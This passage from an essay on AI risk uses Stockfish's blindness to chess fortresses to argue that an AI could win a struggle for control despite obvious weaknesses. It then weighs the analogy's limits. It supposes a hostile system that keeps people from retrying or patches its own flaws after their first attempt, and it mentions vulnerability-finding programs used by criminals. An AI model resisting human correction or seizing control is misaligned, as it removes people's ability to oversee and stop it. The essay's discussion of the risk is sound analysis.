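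Yet a beginner can understand some positions better than Stockfish does. One kind is what chess players call a fortress. For example, White has extra rooks, but a wall of pawns blocks every way in, and Black can move the king back and forth for as long as necessary. A person sees at once that neither side can make progress. Stockfish counts the extra rooks, searches for a win, and keeps scoring White far ahead until its search reaches the point at which the rules allow a draw, after 50 moves by each side with no capture or pawn move.

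Stockfish's developers could probably fix this. They accept a change only if it does well in a long series of test games, and fortresses are so rare that a special method for recognizing them has not been worth the added complexity. The argument is that Stockfish beats people at chess without being better than them at every part of it, and that an AI system might likewise defeat people in a struggle for control of the future while still failing at puzzles that a child can solve. People who start worrying only when AI surpasses them in every respect may therefore start too late.

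The example is a good answer to the belief that a machine with obvious weaknesses cannot be a threat. But misjudging a fortress does fairly little harm. Stockfish overrates its position, moves its rooks around and gets a draw, losing half a point at most. Other flaws can lose whole games, as KataGo's did at Go. People in a struggle with a machine would look for such flaws, and might find one.

People might also run out of time to exploit a flaw in a hostile system. KataGo's attackers could practice against a copy that didn't change, but a hostile system might prevent people from trying again, or might correct the flaw after their first attempt.

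It is also doubtful that chess closely resembles a real struggle for power. Stockfish's opponents must follow the rules and cannot call for help or unplug it. Stockfish also owes its strength partly to millions of test games, and nobody can rehearse taking over a country that many times under realistic conditions. Anyone who infers that a machine would win in the world because another machine wins at chess is giving a game victory the same weight that critics object to elsewhere.

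The Stockfish example refutes the idea that a machine must surpass people at literally everything to take control, but it gives no reason to think that a narrow program could do so. Stockfish is better than people at nearly all of chess and worse in a few unusual positions. By analogy, the dangerous machine would be better than people at nearly everything a struggle for power involves, such as planning, persuasion, earning money and breaking into computers. That is close to Bostrom's definition, which also allows exceptions.

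A narrow program can do serious harm in other ways. A program that could only find flaws like those in Linux would be about as narrow as Chinook, but a criminal who supplied the aims and planning it lacked could use it to break into a great many computers. Defenders could use the same program to find and repair the flaws first, as the AI agents' draft repairs for Linux suggest, but only if they installed the repairs in time.
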